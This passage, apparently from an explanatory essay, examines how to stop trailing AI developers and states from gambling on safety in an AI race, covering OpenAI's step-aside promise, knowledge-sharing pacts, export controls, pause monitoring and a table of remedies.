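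The trigger could also be technical. On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed shared safety standards and limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that developers would need safeguards in place before each step up in capability. Like the capital thresholds for banks, these conditions would be set before anyone was tempted to ignore them. They would be harder to measure, because passing a test does not prove that a model is safe, even if failing one may show that it is dangerous.

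Someone would also need the power to act. Regulators can sell a failed bank's loans and transfer its deposits to another bank. An authority that stopped an AI developer would have to protect the developer's models from theft, keep essential services running and decide who could use the models next. If it sold them to the highest bidder, the buyer might be another trailing developer.

Some developers want outside restraint because they don't think they can slow down alone. *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer. A national rule can stop a trailing company at home from gambling, but it can't stop a foreign rival. Two days after Pachocki's statement, the US Treasury secretary, Scott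 Bessent, said the United States could not pause because China would not.

### Making defeat easier to accept

Bessent added that if China pulled ahead on AI, "nothing else matters". In the race models, that view corresponds to an enmity of about 1, which would justify almost any risk. Rendall and colleagues worry that similar reasoning could lead officials to tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI.

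Sharing the benefits of victory would reduce this pressure. Suppose winning is worth 100 to each of two competitors, losing is worth 40 and a disaster is worth nothing. Enmity is 0.6, and under the one-step rule a competitor would accept up to a 30% added risk of disaster to raise its chance of winning by 20 percentage points. If the winner has to give the loser 20, winning is worth 80 and losing is worth 60. Enmity falls to 0.25, and the competitor would accept an added risk of only about 7% for the same gain.

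It is hard to make the loser believe it will be paid. A company can sign a contract before anyone knows who will win. Under one proposal, the windfall clause, developers would promise to give away part of any extremely large profits. But no court could enforce such a promise against a government with a decisive military advantage.

A second prize can also encourage gambling if, as in Liu's model, the trailing competitor keeps it even when a gamble fails. The prize should therefore go only to competitors that have followed agreed safety rules, which again requires someone to check compliance.

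Whether a trailing competitor gambles depends on how bad it believes defeat would be, as well as on payments. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, question whether the winner of an AI race could completely dominate the losers. If governments believed they could survive losing, they would have less reason to gamble, even if nobody shared anything. But a government that wrongly dismissed the danger of defeat could be very vulnerable.

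A merger with the leader gives the trailing company's shareholders a stake in the leader's success, so they no longer gain from overtaking it. But the merger also reduces competition on price and quality, and may leave the remaining rivals further behind. Companies in rival countries can rarely merge, so this remedy does little about the race between states.

### Does OpenAI's promise to step aside still stand?

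A trailing competitor could promise to help the leader instead of racing it. OpenAI made such a promise in its charter, first published in April 2018. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) before OpenAI did, OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting" that project. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years. The charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work.

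In April 2026, Desmarais (2026) reported in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing* that OpenAI would no longer step aside. The report relied on *Our principles*, a new statement by OpenAI's chief executive, Altman (2026), which does not repeat the promise to step aside. Altman writes only that OpenAI expects periods when it will need to collaborate with governments and other AGI efforts to solve serious problems "before proceeding further".

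OpenAI does not say in the new statement that it is replacing the charter, though. A day after the statement appeared, Willison (2026) noted in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* that the charter's text had not changed since at least March 2019. The promise was still on OpenAI's website in June 2026, so OpenAI seems to have stopped emphasising it without withdrawing it.

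OpenAI's commitment to step aside and help a rival that is close to success was never strong. OpenAI decides whether the rival shares its values and how close it is, and would work out the details case by case. A company that badly wants to win can easily conclude that the conditions don't apply. The rival has promised nothing in return, so OpenAI would give up its chance of winning without any guarantee of a share in the benefits. If OpenAI did step aside, the added researchers and computing power could make the leader safer, but would also speed up its work.

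### Trading knowledge for restraint

A pact is more likely to last if both sides gain something from it. In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) model two states racing to build a transformative AI, which gives a lasting advantage to whoever builds it first. Along the way, the states make smaller discoveries that are useful in themselves. Research costs money and sometimes causes accidents that harm both states.

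Under the pact, the laggard stops its own research. Each time the leader makes a discovery, it gives the laggard one older discovery that it has already tested, so the gap stays the same. If either side breaks the pact, both return to the race permanently. While the pact holds, the leader can be sure of reaching transformative AI first, and the laggard keeps gaining knowledge without doing research. Fewer accidents happen because only the leader is experimenting.

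Whether each side keeps the deal depends on how far ahead the leader is. In one example, the deal holds when the leader is two discoveries ahead. If the gap is one, the laggard prefers to race because it has a good enough chance of winning. If the gap is three or more, the leader stops sharing because it is so likely to win anyway. When the smaller discoveries are less valuable, a distant laggard would drop out or accept a deal, so a wide gap is not a problem.

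Higher stakes can make the pact possible. In the same example, if losing the race is only a quarter as bad, the leader refuses to share at any gap, because it has less to gain from certainty. Under the one-step rule, fear of losing only makes competitors more reckless, because they can respond to it only by taking a risk. Here they can also make a deal.

The leader could offer money instead of knowledge, but then the laggard would fall further behind. Once it was too far back to threaten the leader, the payments would stop. The laggard can foresee this, so it may refuse the deal at the start. A single large payment would not work either, since the laggard could take the money and keep racing. Knowledge keeps the laggard close enough to resume the race if the leader cheats. (In some other versions of the model, however, money works and knowledge doesn't.)

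Stafford and Trager find that the pact can sometimes hold even if the leader cannot see whether the laggard is doing research. The laggard has less reason to cheat when transformative AI is probably a long way off or when accidents are likely and severe.

Their real-world example is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. The United States and the Soviet Union first agreed on a treaty to stop nuclear weapons from spreading. States without them objected that they would get nothing in return, and won guarantees of access to civilian nuclear technology. Around 40 countries are able to build nuclear weapons, but only nine have done so. The treaty is only part of the reason, because many of the others rely on an ally's weapons for protection. Some studies also find that civilian nuclear help makes a country more likely to seek a bomb.

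Permitted and forbidden work would be harder to separate in AI than in nuclear technology. Inspectors can look for signs that a country is turning civilian nuclear technology towards weapons, but research that makes an AI better at programming may also bring it closer to the capability that the pact forbids. A trailing competitor might also refuse to trade anything for knowledge that it can already get by training on the leader's outputs.

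### Should anyone help a laggard or extend a lead?

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, although it has changed the rules several times. A longer lead could give American developers time to be careful, and a rival that is far enough behind may give up.

In Gan's model, a lead can also help sustain an agreement to pause, because each country needs enough time to respond if the other secretly resumes development. Computing power keeps growing during the pause, so the time the follower needs to catch up falls from 12 months at the start to 5.7 months after two years. In Gan's main example, the agreement stops being worth the cost of monitoring after about 19 months, when the catch-up time falls below 6.9 months.

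The agreement could last almost 32 months if monitoring cost half as much, but it would fail from the start if monitoring cost twice as much. Deterring a follower with as much computing power as the leader would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring, so limits on chips could make an agreement easier to keep. These figures are illustrative. Gan does not consider whether chip limits would make the follower less willing to sign.

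The argument against extending a lead is that a rival may become more reckless before it gives up. Under the assumptions of the earlier one-step rule, export controls that cut an evenly matched rival's chance of winning to one in four would raise the risk it accepts. The controls would lower that risk only if they cut the rival's chance much further and losers could also cause disasters.

Export controls can also increase a rival's enmity and push it to make its own chips. The controls don't force the leader to use its extra time for caution, so it may just race further ahead.

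Helping a laggard catch up can increase risk, because two level competitors may each cut safety if a tiny lead would decide the race. But a leader can share safety methods without sharing everything else. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) notes that a leader may share technology without getting anything in return if doing so serves its own interests. In the 1960s, for example, the United States told the Soviet Union about the electronic locks it used to prevent unauthorised nuclear launches.

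In Gan's example, the agreement lasts about 19 months, or 25.5 months if both countries commit to more safety research. Fudenberg and Koh also find that faster progress on safety helps firms sustain a slowdown, although even very fast progress does not rule out a race. The main danger is that safer technology may tempt a laggard to release a system it would otherwise have held back, as in the model by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe.

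| Remedy | What it changes | Best evidence | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| More liability for owners or managers | How much they lose if the firm fails | New England bankers took more risk when they had less to lose | People who are already ruined gamble or hide losses |
| Compulsory insurance | The cost of carelessness before an accident | Insurers have improved safety in some industries but not others | Insurers fail to check, or the harm far exceeds the cover |
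| Early intervention | The chance to place another bet | Distressed American banks rebuilt capital faster for a few years after 1991 | Warning signs come too late, or firms disguise them |
| Shared benefits or a merger | How bad it is to lose | Race models, with no direct test in AI | The winner does not pay, or competition weakens |
| A promise to stop and assist | Whether the laggard keeps racing | None, since no AI developer is known to have done it | The laggard decides that the conditions don't apply |
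| Trading knowledge for restraint | The laggard's reason to do its own research | The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | The gap is too large or small, or the knowledge helps the laggard cheat |
| Export controls | The laggard's chance of catching up | Race models, which disagree | The laggard becomes more desperate without giving up |
| Sharing safety methods | The danger of the laggard's attempts | Race models and Cold War precedents | The laggard releases systems it would have held back |
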